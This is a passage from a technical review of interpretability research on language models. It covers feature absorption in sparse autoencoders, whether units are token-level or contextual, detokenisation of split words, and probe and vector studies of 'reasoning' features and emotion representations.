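Splitting can also leave a broad feature in place but inactive on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word. This is a convenient test because the token alone determines the right answer, so context can't explain why a feature stays inactive.

In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B was given prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and its activations were recorded at that word. In an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 3, one feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and identified such words with an F1 of 0.81. This feature was inactive on " short", even though the model could name the word's first letter and a linear probe could read the letter from the same activations. A feature for variants of "short"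 was active instead.

The direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But its activation was about five times as strong as the general feature's, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Setting it to zero changed the score of S relative to the other letters far more than setting any other feature to zero. Once the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

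The sparsity penalty explains this, as it does the merged features for "the" in physics. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so one feature can represent both the word and its first letter while the general "starts with S" feature stays off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The first was active on 25% of inputs and the second on 5%, always together with the first. The SAE learned to switch off its first feature whenever the second was active. When the four were independent, it recovered all of them exactly. Reconstruction is perfect either way, but the average penalty (in units of $\lambda$) is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 if the SAE keeps the two linked features separate and about 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 with absorption.

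They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Ordinary splitting is less troublesome. One SAE on layer 0 has separate features for tokens that start with "l" and with "L", and anyone who finds both can easily combine them. The general feature's gap at "short" is harder to notice, because its top examples don't show it.

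Later work has turned this into a standard test. *SAEBench* first finds the main features for each letter. To allow for ordinary splits, it keeps adding features as long as each one improves the F1 of a probe by more than a set threshold. *Tree SAE* (2026) sets this threshold at 0.03. The test then takes words whose first letter a probe on the full activations gets right, and checks whether other features make up for what the main ones miss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of related concepts.

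The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied has a similar gap. In their random examples, it is inactive on five instances of "ال", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script feature is active on those same instances. This could be absorption or an ordinary split. Telling them apart would require checking how much of the general feature's direction the second feature contains.

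Absorption complicates the comparison between token tables and written explanations. A table would store a zero for " short" and correctly predict that the general feature is inactive on it, while the explanation "words that start with S" would wrongly predict that it is active. The feature's behaviour on " short" depends only on the token, though the explanation's failure might look like an effect of context.

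### Counting token features

Because of splitting, the same model can appear more or less lexical depending on the dictionary. Suppose "the" makes up a fraction $p$ of all positions, and a feature is active at a constant strength on a fraction $q$ of its occurrences and nowhere else. The feature's token share of variance is

$$\eta^2=\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}$$

A single feature that fires on every "the" has $q=1$ and a token share of 100%. If a larger dictionary replaces it with a hundred features that each fire on a different 1% of the occurrences, each has $q=0.01$ and, with $p=0.05$, a token share of just under 1%. The token still perfectly predicts the sum of their activations, which equals the original feature's activation.

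Token distribution entropy is 0 bits for the original feature and for each of the hundred, since all their activation falls on one token. The number of token features therefore rises from one to a hundred when measured by entropy but drops from one to none when measured by token share, even though the model hasn't changed.

Absorption can also add to the count. A feature for "short" looks lexical, but it may also carry part of something more general, and a larger dictionary has room for more features like this.

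The number of token features thus depends on the dictionary as well as the model. In the samples that Dunefsky and colleagues judged, single-token features were far more common in the SAE than in the transcoder for the same layer. Comparisons between models are more reliable when the dictionaries have the same design, size and sparsity, as in Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random transformers.

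In 2026, Anthropic still described many SAE features as "boring" for safety work because they concern syntax or the specific tokens in which a model expresses a decision. One way to check a single-token label is to train a larger dictionary on the same activations. If the feature splits by context, as the " P" feature did, the label was too coarse. The label is more credible if the feature stays whole in a much larger dictionary, but researchers would still need to test the feature on that token in varied contexts.

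## Tracing how context reaches a unit

If a unit's activation on the same token differs between two passages, the earlier text must have caused the difference. In a standard transformer, earlier text can affect the unit only through attention, so researchers can trace the difference to particular words and to the attention heads that carried the information. The relevant text can be as short as another piece of the same word or as long as a whole document.

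### Truncating, swapping and removing

Let $z_t$ be a neuron's input before the nonlinearity. Leaving normalisation aside, it is a sum of contributions from different parts of the model:

$$z_t = w\cdot e_{x_t}+\sum_h w\cdot o_{h,t}+\sum_m w\cdot m_t+b$$

Here $o_{h,t}$ is what attention head $h$ has added at position $t$, and $m_t$ is the output of an earlier MLP.

The simplest test is to truncate the passage to its last $n$ tokens and run the model again. The smallest $n$ that preserves most of the activation (80%, say) estimates how far back the relevant text lies in that passage. This doesn't show which of the remaining tokens matter, and the estimate can be too low because a head's attention weights sum to one, so the remaining tokens receive larger weights. For example, a neuron that responds to the average of 500 German words may be just as active when only the last 20 are averaged.

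A context swap replaces the text before the current token but keeps the token and its position the same. Under the token-level account, the unit's activation should barely change, so a large change refutes that account for that token. But the new context usually differs in wording, subject and style at once, so the test doesn't show which of these the unit responds to.

To trace how context reaches a unit, one can remove a head's contribution by setting $o_{h,t}$ to zero or to its average. One can also replace it with the head's output on another text, which is called activation patching. If the unit's activation falls, the head was carrying information that affected the unit. The head may still have carried such information even if the activation doesn't fall, because other heads can supply the same information.

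The toy neuron used earlier to illustrate projection has an activation of 2 at "loan" in "bank loan". Cutting the text to "loan", changing it to "river loan", and removing the attention head each reduce the activation to 0. All three tests show that the activation depends on context, but only removing the head shows how the context reaches the neuron.

### Words split into several tokens

Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A table of current tokens has an entry for "astern" but none for the whole word, so it would poorly predict the activation of a unit that responds to "northeastern". Strictly speaking, such a unit depends on context, but it is as lexical as a detector for "weather", which is a single token. Combining the pieces into a representation of the word is called detokenisation. Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, the model usually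 can't do this until it processes the last piece.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found an odd trace of this process using linear probes trained to recover the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both "Wars" and "Star" dropped sharply in the early layers. Accuracy didn't drop this way at "Star" or at most other tokens, but it did at the last token of ordinary multi-token words.

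One explanation is that the model overwrites the pieces once it has formed the whole. But the probes were trained on a random sample of text, so the model might instead keep the pieces in a form they can't detect.

Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score for any sequence of tokens. The score rises when the probes' confidence about tokens inside the sequence falls between layers 1 and 9, and decreases when their confidence about tokens outside it falls. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles, and for Llama 3 only about 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Erasure therefore seems to be a tendency on average, but a poor guide to whether the model treats a particular sequence as a unit.

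Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested directly whether Llama 2 7B represents whole words. They built nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 English words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then used a nearest-neighbour classifier to distinguish words from nonwords based on the model's vector at the last piece. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words it reached only 61%, which suggests that the model represents the completed word and not just the fact that some of its pieces often occur together.

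They also split words that normally have a token of their own, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model puts the word back together, its vector at "ts" should resemble the embedding of "cats". In layer 15, the original word was the closest match in the vocabulary more than 80% of the time. Words that the tokeniser always splits have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the right word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it never did so with a vector from any layer.

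Attention and the MLPs both help combine the pieces of a split word. In the first two or three layers, the second piece of a word attends to the first piece much more than a single-token word attends to whatever precedes it. In later layers it attends less. The MLPs then add vectors that match the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed those vectors, the rate at which they could read the word from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. This drop partly follows from their method, since they used the same kind of matching to choose what to remove. A test of the model's behaviour is more convincing. When a country's name was split in two, the model named the capital correctly 88% of the time. Removing the matching MLP outputs lowered this to 41%, while removing the same number of random ones lowered it to 74%.

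How does a head find the right piece? Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, answered this for the first layer of GPT-2 using only its weights. They split each attention score into six terms. One of them depends on the two tokens but not on their positions, apart from a scaling factor:

$$\frac{e_{x_t}W_{QK}\,e_{x_s}^{\top}}{\sigma_t\,\sigma_s}$$

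The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the $\sigma$ terms come from normalisation. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its highest score of all 50,257 tokens to " sap" and its second highest to "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, this head's scores predict which tokens precede which in real text with an average AUROC of 0.88, where chance is 0.5. Other terms give nearby positions higher scores whatever the tokens are. The analysis covers only one layer and depends on how GPT-2 adds position vectors to embeddings.

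The clearest causal evidence comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which swaps context between pairs of artificially split words. Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". The current token is "or" both times, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one attention layer (layer 1, counting from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run and let the model continue. Over 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched vector and a successful reconstruction of the word the patch came from. Three heads together accounted for 39%. In a control with ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed only 6.2%, against 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure.

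They then reversed the design by using pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". Now copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus delivers a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, though in some it was spread over up to ten layers. They could only study words that also exist as single tokens, so rare words and names may be processed differently.

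In words split into three or more tokens, some of the information about the first token reaches the last one through the tokens in between. This complicates tracing context through attention, because a head that attends only to the previous token may be moving information that came from much further back.

### Phrases

The same problem arises with compounds such as "social security", whose meaning can't be inferred from either word alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that are active on a compound but not when either word is paired with a different word. They tried 21 compounds and found many neurons that seemed to distinguish a compound almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, though, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For "social security", summing the activations of three neurons from one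 layer separated the phrase almost completely from other text.

The analysis had to leave out the first layer. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so a first-layer neuron receives only the current token's embedding, and the token-level account is exactly true for it.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, traced how context reaches neurons near the end of the model. They chose neurons whose output weights closely match one token, such as the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large, and called them next-token neurons. They took the 40 best matches from each of that model's last five layers. For each neuron, they collected the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most.

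They then truncated each prompt as far as they could while keeping at least 80% of the activation. A long news story about a baseball stadium in Oakland, for example, shrank to "while baseball stadiums can come and", after which the neuron promotes " go". The article's subject therefore contributed little, although the truncation alone doesn't show whether "stadiums" mattered or only "come and".

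To find the heads responsible, they computed $w\cdot o_{h,t}$ for every earlier head and counted a head as active if its value was more than two standard deviations above the mean. Some heads were active for only some of a neuron's prompts. One head helps activate the " as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". A neuron for "number" receives input from one head in "peaked at number one" and from another in "mobile number" or "passport number". A unit that promotes a single word can thus respond to several kinds of context, which the label "number" would not show.

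It is less clear how common such tidy cases are. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active and used it to classify new prompts. On a scale where guessing gives about 0.5, the descriptions averaged 0.575 in GPT-2 Large, barely above the 0.558 for randomly chosen neurons. The scores were low partly because GPT-4 failed to notice that some heads responded to any phrase that had already occurred in the prompt. Removing a head lowered the probability of the predicted word more on prompts where the head was active, but the effect was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may do the same job or take over when one is removed.

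### Whole documents

Some neurons are active throughout a document of a certain kind. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over whole passages and looked for single neurons that could identify the passage's language, programming language or source. They found neurons for French, Go code and US patents, among others.

Averaging activations over passages can't rule out that a "French" neuron merely responds to individual French words. Comparing activations on the same token in different kinds of text tests for this, and amounts to a context swap with natural passages. The keyword "return" exists in many programming languages, but a neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B was active on it only in Go, so the current token alone can't predict the neuron's activation.

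Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, raised the loss (the error in predicting the next token) by an average of 8% on French passages and hardly affected other text. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons and may spread the information more widely, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that the language of the text matters less to its predictions.

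In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron that detects German in the same small model. Its activation distinguishes German from English proceedings of the European Parliament with an F1 of 0.97. When they fixed the activation at its average value on English text, the model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

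They split this damage into a direct and an indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the neuron but kept every later component at its original values, so only the neuron's own contribution to the output differed. To measure the indirect effect, they let the later components respond to the change but kept the neuron's own contribution to the output at its original value. Both effects were large. The neuron directly makes common German tokens more likely, and it also enables later neurons to complete German three-token sequences. These later neurons respond to the beginning of a sequence only if the German neuron is active.

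Checkpoints from training show that a unit can track context without the model using that unit much. The German neuron already identified German with an F1 of 0.9 at checkpoint 13, yet removing it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German by only 0.4%. Another 228 neurons also identified German well at some point in training, but most had no noticeable effect on the loss.

### Adding up word cues

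Even if all this is true, a German neuron might not represent anything beyond individual words. Its activation might be the sum of small contributions from each German token in the passage. It would then depend on context, but only on which tokens the context contains.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows that something very close to this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The weight that a head gives to the token at position $i$ is approximately

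$$\frac{p_i\,g(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,g(x_j)}$$

where $p_i$ reflects the head's preference for certain positions and $g(x_i)$ its preference for certain tokens. Six of the twelve heads spread their attention widely and care little about which tokens they see. For these, the denominator is an average over many tokens and varies only moderately from text to text, so one can measure it once on a "calibration text" and treat it as a constant. The six heads together then contribute

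$$\sum_i p_i\,c_j(x_i)$$

to the input of neuron $j$, where $c_j$ assigns one number to each token in the vocabulary. This is a lookup table again, but for the tokens in the context.

Apart from the constants, the table comes entirely from the weights, much like a projection onto the vocabulary. Gibson computed it with " the" as the current token and selected neurons to which at least 20 tokens could make a large contribution. One neuron has high entries for "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" and low ones for "color", "Texas" and "gotten", so it appears to distinguish British and other Commonwealth English from American, though it wasn't active on the calibration text. Other neurons have lists of tokens related to astronomy, religion or elections.

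To check the formula, Gibson put " the" at each position in turn, left the other tokens unchanged and measured the six heads' actual contribution. Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.95, and the formula left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It did worse on texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual proportion of words like "the" and "of". These figures are for the heads' contribution with the current token held fixed, so they don't measure how well the table predicts the neuron's activation on ordinary text.

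It makes sense that a sum works, because first-layer attention can do little more than add up contributions from individual tokens. Each embedding it reads represents only one token and perhaps its position. Two earlier tokens can affect each other's contribution only through the softmax denominator, so a first-layer head can't retrieve the meaning of a phrase. A head in a later layer can, because the vector at "security" may already represent "social security".

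One can test for such combinations by swapping two words separately. Let $u$ and $v$ be words in the context and $u'$ and $v'$ their replacements, with everything else unchanged. The interaction is

$$I=z(u,v)-z(u,v')-z(u',v)+z(u',v')$$

If the unit's input is a sum of word cues, $I$ is zero. Suppose two units are supposed to detect that somebody has died, and we measure their inputs at the full stop:

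| Text before the full stop | Sum of cues | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| "kicked the bucket" | 2 | 3 |
| "kicked the ball" | 1 | 0 |
| "painted the bucket" | 1 | 0 |
| "painted the ball" | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 3 |

The analysis should use the input rather than the activation. If the first unit had a bias of −1.5 followed by a ReLU, it would be active only on "kicked the bucket", even though its input would still be a plain sum. It would also be active on a text about someone who kicked a ball and then painted a bucket.

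None of these studies measured this interaction, but several bear on it. Within words, the evidence favours combination. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords with the same pieces as the real words, in similar positions, so adding up evidence from each piece would hardly help to tell them apart. Busigin and Pinter found that the attention output at the last piece was nearly the same for two words with the same first piece (an average cosine similarity of 0.95), whether or not the model went on to reconstruct the word. The difference appeared in the MLP, which shows that the combining happens there.

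For language neurons, the evidence points more towards cues. The French neuron is also active on French names in text that isn't French, as expected if single words count as evidence. Quirke and colleagues tested their German sequences after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common in German. Although these prompts had no grammar or meaning, removing the German neuron still made the model much worse at completing the sequences. They chose sequences that depend strongly on the neuron and weren't trying to compare random with ordinary German, so the neuron might still respond more strongly to real sentences.

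The later neurons in that model clearly combine information, because they need both the right tokens and a German context. But the model could detect that context by adding up cues from individual words. One could test this directly by shuffling the words of German passages, keeping the final token in place, and comparing the neuron's input before and after. If the input hardly changed, "contains many German words" would be a more accurate label than "German text".

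## Experiments that change the words or the meaning separately

Tracing can show that a unit's activation depends on earlier text, but not whether it depends on that text's wording or its meaning. Researchers test this by writing passages that change one but not the other.

A passage may or may not describe anger, and may or may not contain the word "furious". The table shows how four simple kinds of unit labelled "anger" would respond in each case, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

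| Passage | Responds to the word | Responds to the meaning | Responds to either | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was furious with him" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "She slammed the door in his face" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "They set off at a furious pace" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "She closed the door behind him" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four units respond the same way to the first and last passages, and most natural text is like one of those two. The other passages distinguish the units only when used together. If "furious pace" activates a unit, the unit may respond only to the word, or to either the word or the meaning. If the slammed door doesn't activate it, it may respond only to the word, or only when the word and the meaning are both present.

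### "Reasoning" features and their cue words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on features that appear to detect reasoning. Earlier studies had looked for SAE features that are more active on the step-by-step reasoning many models write before answering than on other text. But written reasoning contains many words like "wait", "first" and "let's", so a feature for one of these words would also be more active on it.

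They selected candidates in the usual way. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning corpus (either hard mathematics problems or general questions) and 1,000 from a large collection of web text, and cut them into passages of 64 tokens. Each feature's score for a passage was its highest activation on any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two mean scores in units of their pooled standard deviation $s$,

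$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations, which cover six models, several layers, both corpora and, in two cases, other ways of ranking.

For each candidate feature, they averaged the activation on each token across the reasoning corpus, then inserted a few of the tokens with the highest averages into ordinary text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting adjacent pairs or triples. A second Cohen's $d$ measured how much the feature's activation increased, comparing 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They called a feature "token-driven" if this $d$ was at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 to 0.8, "weakly token-driven" from 0.2 to 0.5, and "context-dependent" below 0.2.

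In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. With the other eight configurations included, the range is 43% to 96%. The table gives the percentage in each class for five of the configurations.

| Model and layer | Reasoning corpus | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
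| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The headline range includes both large and small effects. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the 43% show small effects, so "sensitive to a few words" describes them better than "driven by tokens".

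Ma and colleagues classify each feature by its strongest result over the eight methods, which pushes features into the higher classes. Random variation contributes little to this. If the inserted tokens had no effect, $d$ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the largest of the eight values would reach 0.2 for fewer than one feature in a hundred. A more serious problem is that a feature counts as token-driven if just one method has a large effect, even if the other seven have none.

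Placing the tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7% of features in the configuration used to compare the methods. Activations on those first tokens can't depend on the passage that follows, so this test is much like running the tokens by themselves, and it shows that they can activate the feature without any reasoning around them. But the start of a text is an unusual position, and the comparison is with unaltered text, so we don't know how much three arbitrary tokens would have raised the activation.

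The size of the increase in activation also matters. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the mean activation over all candidate features was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the best injection and 558 on mathematical reasoning, so injecting a few tokens closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the injection closed only 36% of the gap between medians. A few very active features dominate the means.

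A feature could show a complete rise and still respond to other things. For example, a unit that responds to either the word or the meaning would pass every injection test.

### Token concentration

Ma and colleagues also measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. In the main configurations, it exceeded one half for 30% to 78% of the candidates. Token concentration was lower in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B than in the early and late ones, which is one reason they looked for reasoning features in the middle layers.

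The averages suggest that concentrated features are not the easiest to activate by injection. Concentration was higher for general questions than for mathematics in all seven combinations of model and layer, but injection activated fewer candidates for general questions in five of the seven. On mathematics, layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B had the lowest average concentration of all (0.40), yet injection activated 90% of its candidates, as high a share as in any main configuration.

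Concentration, like token distribution entropy, doesn't measure how much a feature depends on context. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose would score close to 1, but inserting "the" into a recipe wouldn't activate the feature. A feature that responds to any of 500 technical words would score low, even though inserting three of those words into any text might be enough to activate it.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

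Injection had little effect on the remaining candidates, so Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to test up to 20 of them in each configuration. They gave the model each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated the feature. The model then proposed a pattern that the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of text. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original passages. The second kind paraphrased the reasoning, and counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds of five attempts each.

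Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations, and none of the 117 from three other models, as genuine reasoning features. One candidate is active on a passage that plans how to calculate the number of stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven. It is inactive on a paraphrase that describes the subtraction without "I" or "first". It is also active on a passage about someone stocking a break room with coffee, where the words "first", "next", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly" appear. This feature seems to respond to a style of narration.

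I find the paraphrases less convincing than the counterexamples. In another passage that activates the same feature, the writer recalls first considering the state of AI research and then thinking about the areas with the most buzz. The paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. It keeps the conclusion but drops the deliberation, so a feature for deliberation should be inactive on it. Some counterexamples are debatable too. In one that is supposed to contain no reasoning, a reviewer plans step by step how to critique a novel. For that feature, the experiment rules out "reasoning" as a label, but "planning in the first person" still fits.

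The search also looks for exceptions without measuring how common they are. With up to 50 attempts of each kind, it could probably find three exceptions to many detectors that work well on ordinary text. Running the same procedure on a unit that clearly tracks meaning would give a useful comparison.

In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the top three mathematics features in layer 22, adding each feature's direction separately at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but two of the GPQA results are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering probably disrupted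 the model's answers, so the results are weak evidence about what the features represent. Ma and colleagues also point out that steering isn't a reliable test of what a feature represents, since a feature for "wait" could improve answers by making the model write "wait" more often.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty is partly responsible. In their simplified model, the activation vector on a reasoning passage is

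$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every passage. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between passages. It is random, spreads evenly over $m$ other directions, and has an expected squared length of 1. The dictionary $W$ contains exactly these $m+1$ perpendicular directions, so it could represent $h$ perfectly. The code $z$ minimises

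$$\|h-Wz\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, one can solve for each coordinate separately. The penalty moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes those smaller than $\lambda/2$. The cue has a single large coordinate and survives as $a-\lambda/2$. The varying part consists of many small coordinates, each with a typical size of $b/\sqrt m$. Its energy (expected squared length) is $b^2$ before coding, and the theorem limits how much of that remains:

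$$\frac{E\|z_{\text{varying}}\|^2}{b^2}\;\le\;\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt m}{2b}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With $\lambda/b=0.5$, the threshold is $0.25b$.

| Varying dimensions | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Bound on retained energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.25b$ | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | $0.125b$ | 2 | 5% | 1% |

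The exact values, given by a formula in the proof, are far lower than the bound. A cue with $a=b$ would keep 56% of its energy in both cases. So the code keeps much of the cue but loses nearly all of an equally large signal spread over 64 dimensions. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest coordinates.

This differs from absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Here no feature replaces another, and the dictionary is perfect.

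The result assumes that every passage uses all $m$ directions a little. If each passage instead used only one of the 64, at full strength $b$, that coordinate would shrink to $0.75b$ and the code would retain 56% of the energy, just as for the cue. People use SAEs in the hope that activations look more like this second case. The theorem therefore shows what happens if reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread this way. The model also leaves out dictionary training, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

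If reasoning is spread out in this way, a search for individual features will miss it even though the activations contain the information. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out this possibility, or features that respond to a mixture of cue words and reasoning.

### Emotions that the text doesn't name

Research on emotion has the same problem. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tests whether the "emotion circuits" reported in earlier studies detect an emotion or only words like "devastated", which those studies' test passages contained. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion only through the situation, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn across from it, and added 96 neutral scenes. He trained linear probes on activations from six models in the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, taken at the colon after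 "Answer" so that the current token was always the same.

The probes separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly (AUROC 1.000) in all six models. They were worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed when it had no emotion words. Their performance was 4.6–6.7% lower than on ordinary test passages in the one-billion-parameter models and 1.1–1.9% lower in the larger ones. Vivid neutral stories scored 0.04 on the emotion probe, compared with 0.999 for emotional ones, so the probe wasn't just responding to detailed writing.

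*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) describes a larger set, which pairs 192 emotional scenes with neutral versions that have the same characters, objects and approximate length. In one pair, a father looks at his daughter's college fund statement. In the emotional version his brother has emptied the account, and in the neutral one the balance has grown by four percent.

Neither version contains emotion words, so they can't cause any internal difference between the two, but other words could. VADER, which adds up scores for individual words, also rated the two versions differently, because words like "death", "died" and "wrong" are more common in the emotional scenes. The test statistic reported for VADER corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, far below what the probes achieved on the smaller set. But VADER uses a fixed word list, and a classifier trained on the words of these scenes would be a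 fairer comparison.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all stories for that emotion. If $\bar h_e$ is the result for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

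$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}$$

They also removed the directions that account for half the variance in emotionally neutral text. A vector's activation is the projection of the residual stream onto it, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Emotion vectors are therefore averaged directions, not SAE features, and were chosen without a sparsity penalty.

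As Keeman notes, stories written to order like these tend to name the emotion, so the vectors might represent little more than emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 12 messages to the model that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. They read the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. A table based only on the current token would predict the same value for every message, since that token is always the colon. The vector for the intended emotion generally matched its own message well. However, some messages contain strong verbal hints, such as "I want to scream" at the end of the one for anger and "I feel terrible" at the end of the one for guilt.

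Another test removes almost all such hints by changing only the dose in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The activations at the colon change as the dose goes from safe to dangerous. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. At the digit, early layers show no systematic difference between the two doses. In late layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the higher dose, and the difference is largest at the colon, even though the wording is cheerful.

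The current token alone can't explain these results, but a sum of cues from earlier words still could, if "8" counted as more alarming than "1" whatever the topic. One could test this by putting the same numbers into a sentence about steps walked and calculating the interaction between number and topic, as in the test for "kicked the bucket".

Another experiment comes closer to ruling out a simple sum of cues. In 16 scenarios, two people feel different emotions, and a later sentence mentions both people again. Both emotion words are in the context by then, so a simple sum would raise both vectors at each mention. Instead, in later layers, mentioning a person mainly reactivated that person's emotion. The model must therefore have combined each emotion with the person who felt it.

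Other tests also show that the same kind of vector can look lexical in early layers and contextual in late ones. When a user reports feeling or not feeling an emotion, early layers respond to the emotion word in both cases, while in late layers the activation for the negated version falls almost to zero. In another pair of prompts, a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and the same description of an anniversary party follows. On the shared words, early-layer activations hardly differ between the two prompts, but late-layer activations still reflect how the marriage is going.

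At the colon, the emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotional tone of what comes next, so "the user's emotion" would still be the wrong label for the activation there. All 12 messages also activated the "loving" vector, perhaps because the model was about to give a sympathetic answer. On eight other prompts, the vectors' values over the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their values at the colon, but only 0.59 with their values at the end of the user's message.

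The results of Sofroniew et al. and Ma et al. are compatible, because a model can have a direction that tracks a concept even if no single SAE feature does. The two papers also studied different concepts, and reasoning may be harder than sadness to capture in one direction.

### Other languages, images and code

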